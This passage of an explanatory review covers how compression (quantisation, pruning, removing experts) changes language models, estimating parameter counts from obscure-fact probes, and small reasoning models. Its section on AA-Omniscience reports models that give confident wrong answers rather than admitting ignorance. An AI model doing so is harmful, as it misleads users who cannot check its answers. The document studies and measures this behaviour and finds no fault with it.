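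The figures from human raters are also imprecise. With 150 independent comparisons, a win rate of 42% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it only just excludes an even split. The 44.8% average across the four languages other than English is more reliable. Results for single languages varied a lot, with falls of 4.6% in Spanish and Korean and 7.4% in English. On the easier Dolly prompts, the average fall was only 4.1%, and Japanese raters slightly preferred the 4-bit copy. The ratings are stronger evidence that quantisation harms performance on difficult requests than that it harms performance in particular languages.

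Quantisation did more damage on harder tasks in the automatic tests too. At 4 bits, Cohere's 35-billion-parameter model lost 2.0% on MMLU but 13.1% on mathematics problems that take several steps. The average losses looked small partly because some tests had little room for change. For example, the 103-billion-parameter model replied in the language of the prompt 99.2% of the time both before and after quantisation.

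Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) report a more reassuring result in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They studied a popular quantisation method that gives more bits to the weights that matter most on a sample text. Because that text is usually English, they wanted to know whether performance in other languages suffered. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B with sample texts in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, and tested each on English and Norwegian questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, the language of the sample made no significant difference. Scores also fell only slightly as the file shrank from 131.4 gigabytes to 22.8, or less than 3 bits per parameter.

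The title claims more than the experiment tested. The significance tests compared the sample languages with one another but did not compare the loss in Norwegian with the loss in English. Borgersen and Goodwin also made the model answer each multiple-choice question by choosing one valid option. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores of the weakest copies by preventing them from ignoring the instructions. They used no human raters. Their findings are compatible with Marchisio's, whose automatic tests also showed small losses.

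### The same accuracy with different answers

A model's score can stay the same while many of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested Cohere's 103-billion-parameter Command R+ on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model scored 69.5% at both 16 bits and 8 bits, but 12.4% of its answers changed, with 82 going from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips.

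On MMLU, a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 62.4%, compared with 63.2% for the original. About 3.2% of all answers flipped from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right. The 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points, and 10.7% of its answers flipped in either direction. Removing weights or whole layers instead of rounding weights also steadily increased the number of flips, while accuracy hardly changed.

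The gains nearly match the losses, which seems odd because a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding acts like noise, which changes answers more easily when the margin is small, so 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, presumably because the model's second choice was often correct.

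This explanation makes flips less alarming, because many of them replace one near-guess with another and need not involve any loss of knowledge. A larger study, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), supports the comparison with noise. It examined 802 altered copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For a given overall shift in a model's probabilities, rounding, pruning and random noise changed nearly the same number of tokens. That holds only for moderate damage. Rounding weights to 2 bits in the simplest way changed 94 to 100% of the choices. The study did not measure how much harm each change did.

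Dutta and colleagues looked for the cost in longer answers. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with a follow-up each, and had GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.43, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The follow-ups suffered more than the opening questions:

| Version of Llama 2 70B | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
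| Original, 16 bits | 7.50 | 7.35 |
| Six compressed copies | 7.21 to 7.43 | 6.39 to 7.01 |

That difference matters to a specialist who works with a model for many turns, since most of the work happens after the first question. But the marks are noisy. One 8-bit copy lost 0.2 points even though only 0.26% of its MMLU answers had flipped, and one 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points.

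Dutta and colleagues also read the models' answers. One prompt asked what happens to the radius and period of a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. In a circular orbit the speed is √(GM/r), so a slower satellite must be on a larger orbit with a longer period. The original model answered correctly. The 8-bit copy answered that the radius would shrink, and the 4-bit copy added that the period would stay the same. Dutta and colleagues also accepted the original model's explanation, but a physicist would not. In that explanation, the satellite loses kinetic energy, keeps its potential energy and therefore has to climb to conserve energy, which is self-contradictory. Quantisation may have removed a correct conclusion here, but the original model's reasoning was already unsound.

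### Facts fail before patterns in the prompt

Unlike quantisation, pruning reduces the parameter count, and its simplest form sets individual weights to zero. Suppose a unit computes 0.7a − 0.31b + 0.12c + 0.02d from four inputs. If d is usually around 50 and the other inputs around 1, the last term contributes the most even though its weight is the smallest. Modern pruning methods therefore run sample text through the model and try to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original.

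Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, used such methods on models of up to 33 billion parameters and separated two abilities. One was recalling facts from training. The other was in-context learning, by which they meant using information in the prompt. They asked how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

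| Task | Weights that could go |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no supporting text | 30% |
| Questions from a knowledge database, no supporting text | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a text that contains the answer | 50% |
| Search-engine questions, with a text that contains the answer | 60% |
| Questions with a text that gives an invented answer | 70% |
| Learning a pattern from 32 examples in the prompt | 60 to 70% |

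The invented answers rule out the possibility that the model was answering from memory. If the text gives the wrong author for a novel and the model repeats that name, it must have taken the name from the text. In the last task, each example was a list of four numbers with a label, and the model had to label a new list. Making the task harder by lengthening the lists did not change the result.

Jin and colleagues then compared models of different sizes that other researchers had trained separately on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered accuracy on trivia by more than 5%. When the prompt contained the answer, even a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest one. Because these models hadn't been pruned, this is direct evidence that more parameters store more facts. It also suggests that a small model with a good search engine can do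 much of what a larger model can.

The tasks that survived were simple, though, such as copying a name out of a paragraph or separating lists of numbers. The experiment shows that some ways of using a prompt need few parameters, but it did not test difficult reasoning, such as applying a statute to an unusual case.

Jin and colleagues also found that pruning 60% of the feed-forward layers of a 13-billion-parameter model harmed trivia answers much more than pruning 60% of its attention layers, which gather information from the context. The two kinds of layer were about equally important for learning patterns from the prompt. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are feed-forward layers, so removing them ought to damage factual knowledge before other abilities.

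### Removing half of the experts

Engineers who remove whole experts get a smaller file that ordinary software can load. In 2025, a team led by the chip company Cerebras published a method called REAP for deciding which experts should go. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, gave each expert j the score

S_j = average of g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to it

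where f_j(x) is the expert's output, ‖f_j(x)‖ the size of that output, and g_j(x) the weight that the router gives it. The experts with the lowest scores are deleted. The average covers only the tokens that an expert actually processes, so a rarely used expert can still get a high score if it contributes a lot when the router picks it.

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from several models without any further training. These are average scores in percent:

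| Model | Total parameters | Coding, intact | Coding, halved | Multiple choice, intact | Multiple choice, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1,026 billion | 63.1 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 63.6 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 107 billion | 58.0 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.5 billion | 55.8 | 54.1 | 72.1 | 50.3 |

Kimi K2 lost about 1% of its coding score and 18% of its multiple-choice score. Qwen3-30B lost 3% and 30%. The paper's abstract correctly calls the compression near-lossless on code generation for the two largest models, but a buyer who read only that would not expect the multiple-choice losses. Kimi K2's score for using software tools over several turns also fell, from 35.5 to 16.4, while Qwen3-Coder's hardly changed.

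The pruned models kept their coding ability largely because the team chose which experts to keep by running samples of code. When the team used general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the pruned models scored zero. Using web text improved multiple-choice scores only slightly, so the code samples were not the only cause of the loss of broad knowledge.

Later work suggests that the method of removal also matters. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares REAP with a method that removes small units inside the experts. At 75% retention on GLM-4.7-Flash, the two methods scored within 1.2 points of each other on coding, but the newer method scored 69.4 to REAP's 61.6 on MMLU, and 68.1 to 55.4 on a similar exam in Chinese. So a more selective cut would have kept some of the knowledge that REAP deletes. On Qwen3 with half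 removed, though, REAP kept more of the overall score.

*When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) gives an example of how such a loss might look to a specialist. A copy of gpt-oss-20b pruned with REAP was asked about a charge near a grounded metal sphere. Physicists solve this problem by replacing the sphere with an imaginary charge, and the energy is then half that of two real charges. The pruned model set the problem up just as the intact model had, but left out the factor of one half. The paper attributes this to the loss of physical knowledge stored in the deleted experts. One wrong answer cannot establish that, since compression also changes answers at random. But a reader without training in physics would miss this kind of error, because everything before the last step is correct.

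In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) pruned Qwen3-30B for the web-hosting company Hostinger and tested it on five of the company's real tasks, with 2,000 cases each. With half its experts removed, the model kept 99.1% of its quality on three short tasks, such as copying a brand name out of a description, but only 70.3% on two writing tasks. Most of the loss on marketing emails came from broken formats, faulty layouts on mobile phones and text that ran on without stopping, rather than from poor content.

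Here the model kept its ability to choose an answer and lost its ability to write one, while Lasby's models did the opposite, so neither ability can be assumed to survive pruning. The contents of the prompts may explain the difference. The prompts for Hostinger's short tasks contained almost everything the model needed, like Jin's questions with supporting text, whereas many multiple-choice exams require stored knowledge. Hostinger's emails were also long, typically about 2,700 tokens, and customers wanted them in 35 languages. Answers made up only 8.7% of the sample text that Rasymas and Kvedaras used to select experts, so the experts most useful for writing may have scored too low.

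### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models may be more exposed to this kind of damage because they write long chains of thought before they answer, and an early error can affect everything after it. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which REAP cut Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, from 256 experts per layer to 64. 2-bit storage then reduced the file to 11.6 gibibytes, small enough for a 16-gigabyte graphics card. The resulting model tended to get stuck repeating itself.

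The paper traces this model's loops to pruning, not 2-bit rounding. Other models may differ, since the paper also cites reports of similar loops after aggressive quantisation alone. It compares several repairs, from stopping a looping reply and trying again to retraining the remaining experts, and recommends retrying first. Retrying can help only if the model still reaches the answer some of the time. A loop is therefore weaker evidence of a lost ability than a confident wrong answer, although a user waiting for a reply may notice little difference.

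Small losses at each step can also add up without a loop. The 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B flipped 18.5% of its answers on GSM8K, which takes several steps per problem, and 4.3% on trivia, which takes one. Dutta and colleagues point out that the trivia was also easier for the model, so the number of steps is only part of the explanation. Command R+ kept its GSM8K score at 8 bits but fell from 69.5% to 50.3% at 4 bits, so testing only the 8-bit version would not have revealed the drop.

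### Whether a model needs its size only while it learns

If a developer can delete half of a model's parameters and keep its coding ability, perhaps the model needed those parameters to learn but does not need them to run. In *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020), Zhuohan Li, Eric Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley applied this idea by advising developers with a fixed budget to train a large model for a short time and then shrink it, instead of training a small one for longer. They found that larger models often need few enough training steps to make up for the extra computation in each step, and that these models tolerate more rounding and pruning.

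The lottery-ticket hypothesis offers a reason why pruning might work. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed it in 2019 after experiments on small image networks. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values, and trained again. The reduced network, often with less than a fifth of the weights, learned as well as the full one. When they gave it new random values instead, it learned more slowly and ended up worse. They concluded that a large network contains some smaller networks that happen to start with good values, which they called winning tickets. A larger network contains more small networks, so it is more likely to include a winning ticket, and the rest can be removed after training.

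Both arguments support the view that more parameters help a model find better rules, but they also imply that a small model can hold those rules once a larger model has found them. Gwern expected the same of a catapulted model.

The pruning experiments support this for some abilities. Jin's models could still learn patterns from a prompt after losing 60% of their weights, and Kimi K2 could still program after pruning. Rounding also harmed larger models less. At 4 bits with grouped steps, Cohere's 103-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.9% on the automatic tests in languages other than English, while the 35-billion-parameter one lost 2.8%.

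A pruned model can score lower on broad knowledge than a much smaller intact one. After Lasby and colleagues halved Kimi K2, it still had more than 500 billion parameters, but it averaged 64.3 on multiple-choice tests. The intact Qwen3-30B, with about a seventeenth as many parameters, averaged 72.1. The halved model still led on coding, by 62.4 to 55.8. The comparison is rough because two companies trained these models on different text, and some retraining after the cut might have recovered part of the loss. But a trained model stores facts in its parameters, so removing parameters loses some of those facts.

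The lottery-ticket experiments could not have revealed such a loss, because Frankle and Carbin trained each network on a single task and judged the pruned network on that same task. A language model has thousands of uses, and the weights that are enough for programming may not be enough for medicine or Finnish. If each subject needs a somewhat different set of weights, a model that has to serve all of them may need most of its weights. This is consistent with the collapse in coding ability when Lasby's team used general web text to choose which experts to keep.

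Another possible reason pruning did little harm is that the large models had not trained on enough text to use all their weights. Jin's results count against this, at least for models of that time. One model had trained on 77 tokens per parameter and others on fewer than 15, yet in both cases pruning damaged fact recall before in-context learning. Many small models now train on over a thousand tokens per parameter, and they may have far fewer unused weights.

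None of these studies ran the crucial test of the claim that large models learn better rules. That test would prune a large model to the size of a small one trained on the same text, then give both models unfamiliar problems with all the necessary facts in the prompt. If the pruned model did better, its original size would have helped it learn something that a small model can store but did not learn from the same text. Jin's number patterns supplied all the facts but were too simple to settle the question, and coding benchmarks contain many familiar problems.

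The difference between total and active parameter counts may partly explain why pruned models lose knowledge before skills, but it cannot fully explain it. Removing half of Kimi K2's experts roughly halved its total count but left its active count at 32 billion, and the model lost mostly knowledge. That would fit if facts depend on the total count and a skill such as programming depends more on the active count. But Jin's dense models also lost facts first, even though every weight removed from them was active.

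## Estimating a model's size from the obscure facts it knows

Pruning a model removes facts along with parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimated a model's parameter count from the facts it knows. Outsiders can use this method on closed models because it only requires asking the model questions.

The method needs facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year a particular museum opened. The model must either store that year or guess. If the museum could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and specifying one takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. Li calls such facts incompressible because better training cannot reduce the number of bits needed to store them.

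### How many facts fit in a parameter

If each parameter can hold b bits of factual knowledge, a model with P parameters can hold bP bits. The number F of 9-bit facts it knows is therefore limited:

F ≤ bP / 9

To measure b, researchers need facts whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer, all drawn at random from fixed lists. Their list had 67,200 birth dates, so a birth date takes 16 bits. A whole biography takes about 48 bits, plus about 5 for the name if there are four million people. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on these biographies and used each model's predictions to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

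Capacity levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter once a model had met each fact some 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold about 3.8 million of these people. The figure was nearly the same for every size and design they tried, even without feed-forward layers, although Jin's pruning experiments suggest that ordinary models keep many of their facts there. Other conditions lowered it:

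| Training and storage | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen about 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| The same, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| Each fact seen about 100 times | 1 |
| Each fact seen about 100 times, amid seven times as much junk text | about 0.05 |

Junk text had the largest effect, a twentyfold loss, but putting a marker such as a website's name before every useful passage reduced the loss to twofold.

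Other kinds of data give different values. Morris and colleagues got their 3.6 bits per parameter from strings of random tokens. Storing the parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

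At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds at most 14 billion bits, or just over 1.5 billion facts of 9 bits each. The real number must be much lower, because the same parameters also have to store the names of the museums, the grammar of several languages and everything else the model can do, and because most obscure facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text.

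Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A 7-billion-parameter model that doesn't know an obscure fact from Wikipedia may therefore have had room for it but failed to learn it from a few mentions. A larger model may know more rare facts partly because it needs fewer mentions to learn each one, rather than only because it can store more. Li cites a 2024 experiment by Chang and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion.

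### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Six reference models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. None of the six can answer the questions in the seventh tier. The questions include the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the seventh.

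GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions. Even when Li asked for harder ones, about 82% of its questions were in the two easiest tiers, presumably because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Li therefore took the hardest questions from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists. For each scientist, a model had to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

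A model's score A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N, the parameter count in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, so log₁₀ N is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or 3.67, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters. An error of 0.08 in the score would change the estimate more than threefold. Li's 90% interval extends about threefold in either direction, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

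Three models not used in the fit allow a rough check. Li estimates that Grok 4 has 2.0 trillion parameters, while Musk's statements imply 3 trillion. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Li estimates 1.4 trillion, and the actual figure is 1.02 trillion. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion, roughly a third of its reported 1.8 trillion. All three errors are within the stated range, but the method can't distinguish a model of 2 trillion parameters from one of 4 trillion.

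Which facts a model knows also depends on how often they are written down, as well as on the model's size. Li found that models often know a famous institution or landmark without knowing its dates. For the most prominent subjects in the Wikidata questions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models also gave confident wrong answers to questions about years up to 47% of the time, compared with less than 1% for capital cities. Specialists should therefore expect models to invent details that writers seldom mention, even about well-known subjects.

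### An audit and a revision

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two writers on LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the code and published an audit, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They found two major problems.

One problem was in the scoring. The first version gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model with 10 right answers, 150 wrong ones and 40 refusals in a tier would score −0.7. Li's paper said that negative tier scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This lifted the average score of models below 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05. Models above 500 billion parameters, which guess wrong less often, gained only 0.06. The fitted line became much flatter, so a high score corresponded to far more parameters. Removing the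 floor at zero lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90% interval.

The other problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 were about someone who shares a name with another well-cited researcher. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in. The only accepted answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

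Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence treat the size of the drop as evidence that such estimates depend too heavily on how the researcher scores the answers. They do not claim that 1.5 trillion is right.

Li revised the paper in response. Wrong answers and refusals now both score zero, so no tier's score can be negative and a floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions, which changed individual estimates by less than 5%. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is the 4.7 trillion calculated above. Restoring the old penalty gives 4.9 trillion with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it.

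The new scoring favours models that guess. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has 892 billion parameters, but that the later Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model, and treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. If wrong answers again lose a point, with the floor in place, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion.

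The audit confirmed that scores rise with the logarithm of parameter count. Benjamin and Lawrence found nearly the same slope in every reasonable subset of the open models. They also confirmed that newer models score no higher than older ones of the same size. In Li's revised analysis of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. The "densing law", a proposed rule that the parameters needed for a given capability halve every three and a half months, therefore doesn't hold for obscure facts.

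Slow progress is still possible, since at the upper end of Li's confidence interval, a new model would know as much as a model from the year before with nearly twice as many parameters. Reasoning at length before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and didn't help at all on the most obscure tier. One would expect this, because a model can't work out such facts by reasoning.

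### Total parameters for facts, active parameters for reasoning

Li's data also suggest that how much a mixture-of-experts model knows depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Among 41 such models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence agree that total parameters matter more but think these percentages exaggerate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much. They prefer to compare typical errors in predicting a model's size, which in the first version were 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones. More convincingly, they found that a model with 600 billion total parameters knows about as much as a dense model of the same size, even if only 37 billion of its parameters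 are active.

Those models came from many companies and had different training text. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison because it trained its own dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text. It began with two artificial tasks. In one, a model memorised a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, however few were active. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, a model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points that it had not seen before. Adding experts improved results little, while making the model wider helped consistently.

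They also proved that some problems of this kind need width. In a one-layer transformer, the attention step condenses the whole input into a short list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, before the router picks an expert. If the list is too short, it can't hold enough information about the connections to determine whether a two-step path exists between two points. The experts receive only this list, so adding more of them can't recover what it leaves out. The proof covers only one layer, and a deeper model may be able to gather the missing information in its other layers.

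The same pattern appeared when Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Scores on factual questions followed total parameters. On common-sense and mathematics questions, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total. In mathematics, all but the smallest mixture-of-experts models also had a larger gap than dense models between their scores on problems from the training text and on similar new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more.

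This experiment comes close to separating the storage of facts from the learning of general rules. The additional experts gave the models more room for facts without a matching improvement in reasoning. That fits the result of pruning Kimi K2, where removing half the experts mostly removed knowledge. The experiment is still consistent with the claim that larger models learn better rules, because the wider dense models reasoned better and width adds parameters too. But width also adds computation for every token, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more parameters from that of more computation.

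### Knowing when not to answer

A small model that knows fewer facts could still be safe to use if it reliably admitted what it didn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tested this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. One question was which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The models had no search engine and were instructed to admit ignorance rather than give a wrong answer.

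Jackson and colleagues calculated two separate rates:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The second rate, the hallucination rate, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly. Among open models, accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, or 39 right and 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. Anthropic's cheaper Claude 4.5 Haiku had rates of 16% and 26%, or 16 right and 22 wrong answers. GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly, but a user who couldn't check its answers would also have received more than twice as many false ones.

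Results on Li's questions also suggest that a model's tendency to guess comes from its training, not its size. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed a question, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer 98 to 99% of the time. For the nano and mini versions of GPT-5, from the same company, the figure was 3 to 4%.

Jackson and colleagues combine right and wrong answers in a single index:

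index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

A model that declined every question would score 0 on this index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. Two Nvidia models with 9 and 49 billion parameters scored higher than others of similar or larger size, but a good score doesn't establish that a small model knows much. Someone choosing a model for specialist work should look at both rates. Frequent refusals matter less if the model has a search engine, but confident errors are dangerous because they give the user no reason to search.

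### Whether broad knowledge helps a model reason

There is strong evidence that larger models store more facts, but this does not by itself show that they learn better general rules. Li's comparison of tests suggests that the two do not always improve together. Across the 30 open models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size accounts for 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in scores on Li's factual questions. Li explains this by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that support skills and those that handle language, and argues that better training reduces only the number needed for skills and language. This division is an assumption, since Li's test measures only the facts.

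Defenders of large models can reply that knowledge and reasoning are harder to separate in real work. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs stored knowledge even to use a search engine well, because it has to understand the context and the acronyms before it can write a good query. The argument extends to expert work. A model that has never learned that a legal doctrine exists won't search for it or notice that it applies, even with a complete law library available, unless the user knows to mention it. If a model doesn't know the rare disease behind a patient's symptoms, a doctor who asks about them may get a competent discussion of common diseases instead. In both cases, the mistake would look like poor reasoning, although a missing fact caused it.

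The evidence for this argument is thin. Jackson and colleagues offer one example of a chat in which models with little stored knowledge did worse, and they cite a 2024 study of how models combine stored knowledge with information in the prompt. Their own results also complicate the argument, because models with high scores on a composite of ten other tests, covering areas such as coding, science and tool use, did not reliably have strong stored knowledge. However, many of those tests may supply the necessary facts or need only common ones, in which case they would not reveal the weakness.

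A model's capacity to store facts could also affect how it learns rules, but two experiments on small networks suggest different effects. Huang's network had to be far larger to learn addition when it also had to memorise arbitrary data, so extra capacity helped it find the rule. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise particular examples until their capacity is full and only then start to replace them with general patterns, so a larger model trained on a small amount of text would reach that point later. Today's language models train on far more text than they can memorise, so even the largest are well past that point, though Huang's result could still apply because they learn a mixture of rules and facts.

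## Small models that reason well, and what they still lack

If stored facts take up most of a large model's parameters, a much smaller model might reason just as well, and some small models now come close in mathematics. On 4 December 2026 the Chinese company ModelBest released an open model that fits on a phone. According to Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), it scored 123 out of 126 on an AI version of that year's Chinese Mathematical Olympiad.

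Two years earlier, researchers from ModelBest and Tsinghua University had proposed the densing law, the most general argument against size. Under this law, the number of parameters a model needs for a given level of performance halves about every three months.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare a model's actual size with the size its test scores suggest:

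capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size at which a standard reference model would get the same score, and its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count. ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had a density of about 3, so it scored like a reference model with about 12 billion.

To calculate effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained six tiny models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on MiniCPM-3-4B's training text. They fitted a curve, similar to Hoffmann's, that predicts a model's loss on correct test answers from its size and amount of training text. The tiny models mostly did no better than guessing on the tests themselves, so the team used larger, fully trained models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score. They then use both curves in reverse,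 converting a model's score into a loss, and that loss into the size a reference model would need if it trained on one trillion tokens.

They applied this method to 29 open models straight from pretraining, using five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Then they fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density at time t, measured in days since the release of the first Llama model in February 2023. A was about 0.0073, so the highest density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model with about 9 billion parameters could match one with 100 billion from the year before.

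Benjamin and Lawrence, who audited Li's test of obscure facts, call this result suspicious. One of their objections is that the reference models are small. The density of Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, depends on a curve that Xiao's team fitted to models no more than 1/500 of its size.

They also object that the law is based on parameter count and leaves out compute. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a small model's density by training it on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues themselves credit most of the growth to more and better training text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the reference model, and its density was below 0.1.

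Density also rises if test questions leak into the training text, a bias that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Bojie Li found that the law does not extend to obscure facts. The law is good evidence that developers keep getting more out of each parameter on common tests, but they can't use it to predict how small a capable model could eventually become.

Shrinking a finished model usually lowered its density. Of the pruned and distilled models that Xiao and colleagues checked, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. They suspect developers trained the others too little after shrinking them.

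### The best small reasoning models of 2026

The best documented small reasoning model of 2026 is VibeThinker-3B, a dense model from the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compare it with models up to 300 times larger. The table gives percentages for AIME, an American school contest, for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 harder problems of Olympiad standard, for the programming test LiveCodeBench, and for the science exam GPQA Diamond:

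| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 91.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

Other developers report similar results. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a model with 20 billion total and 2 billion active parameters that scored 92.1% on AIME 2024. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presents a 276-billion-parameter model as comparable to the company's 975-billion-parameter one in reasoning, tool use and following instructions.

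VibeThinker's developers started from an existing 3-billion-parameter model for programming. They had stronger models write several solutions to each problem, kept the full reasoning of those that reached the right answer, and trained the small model on it. Then they trained it on its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer could check. They gave the most weight to problems it solved about half the time, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves.

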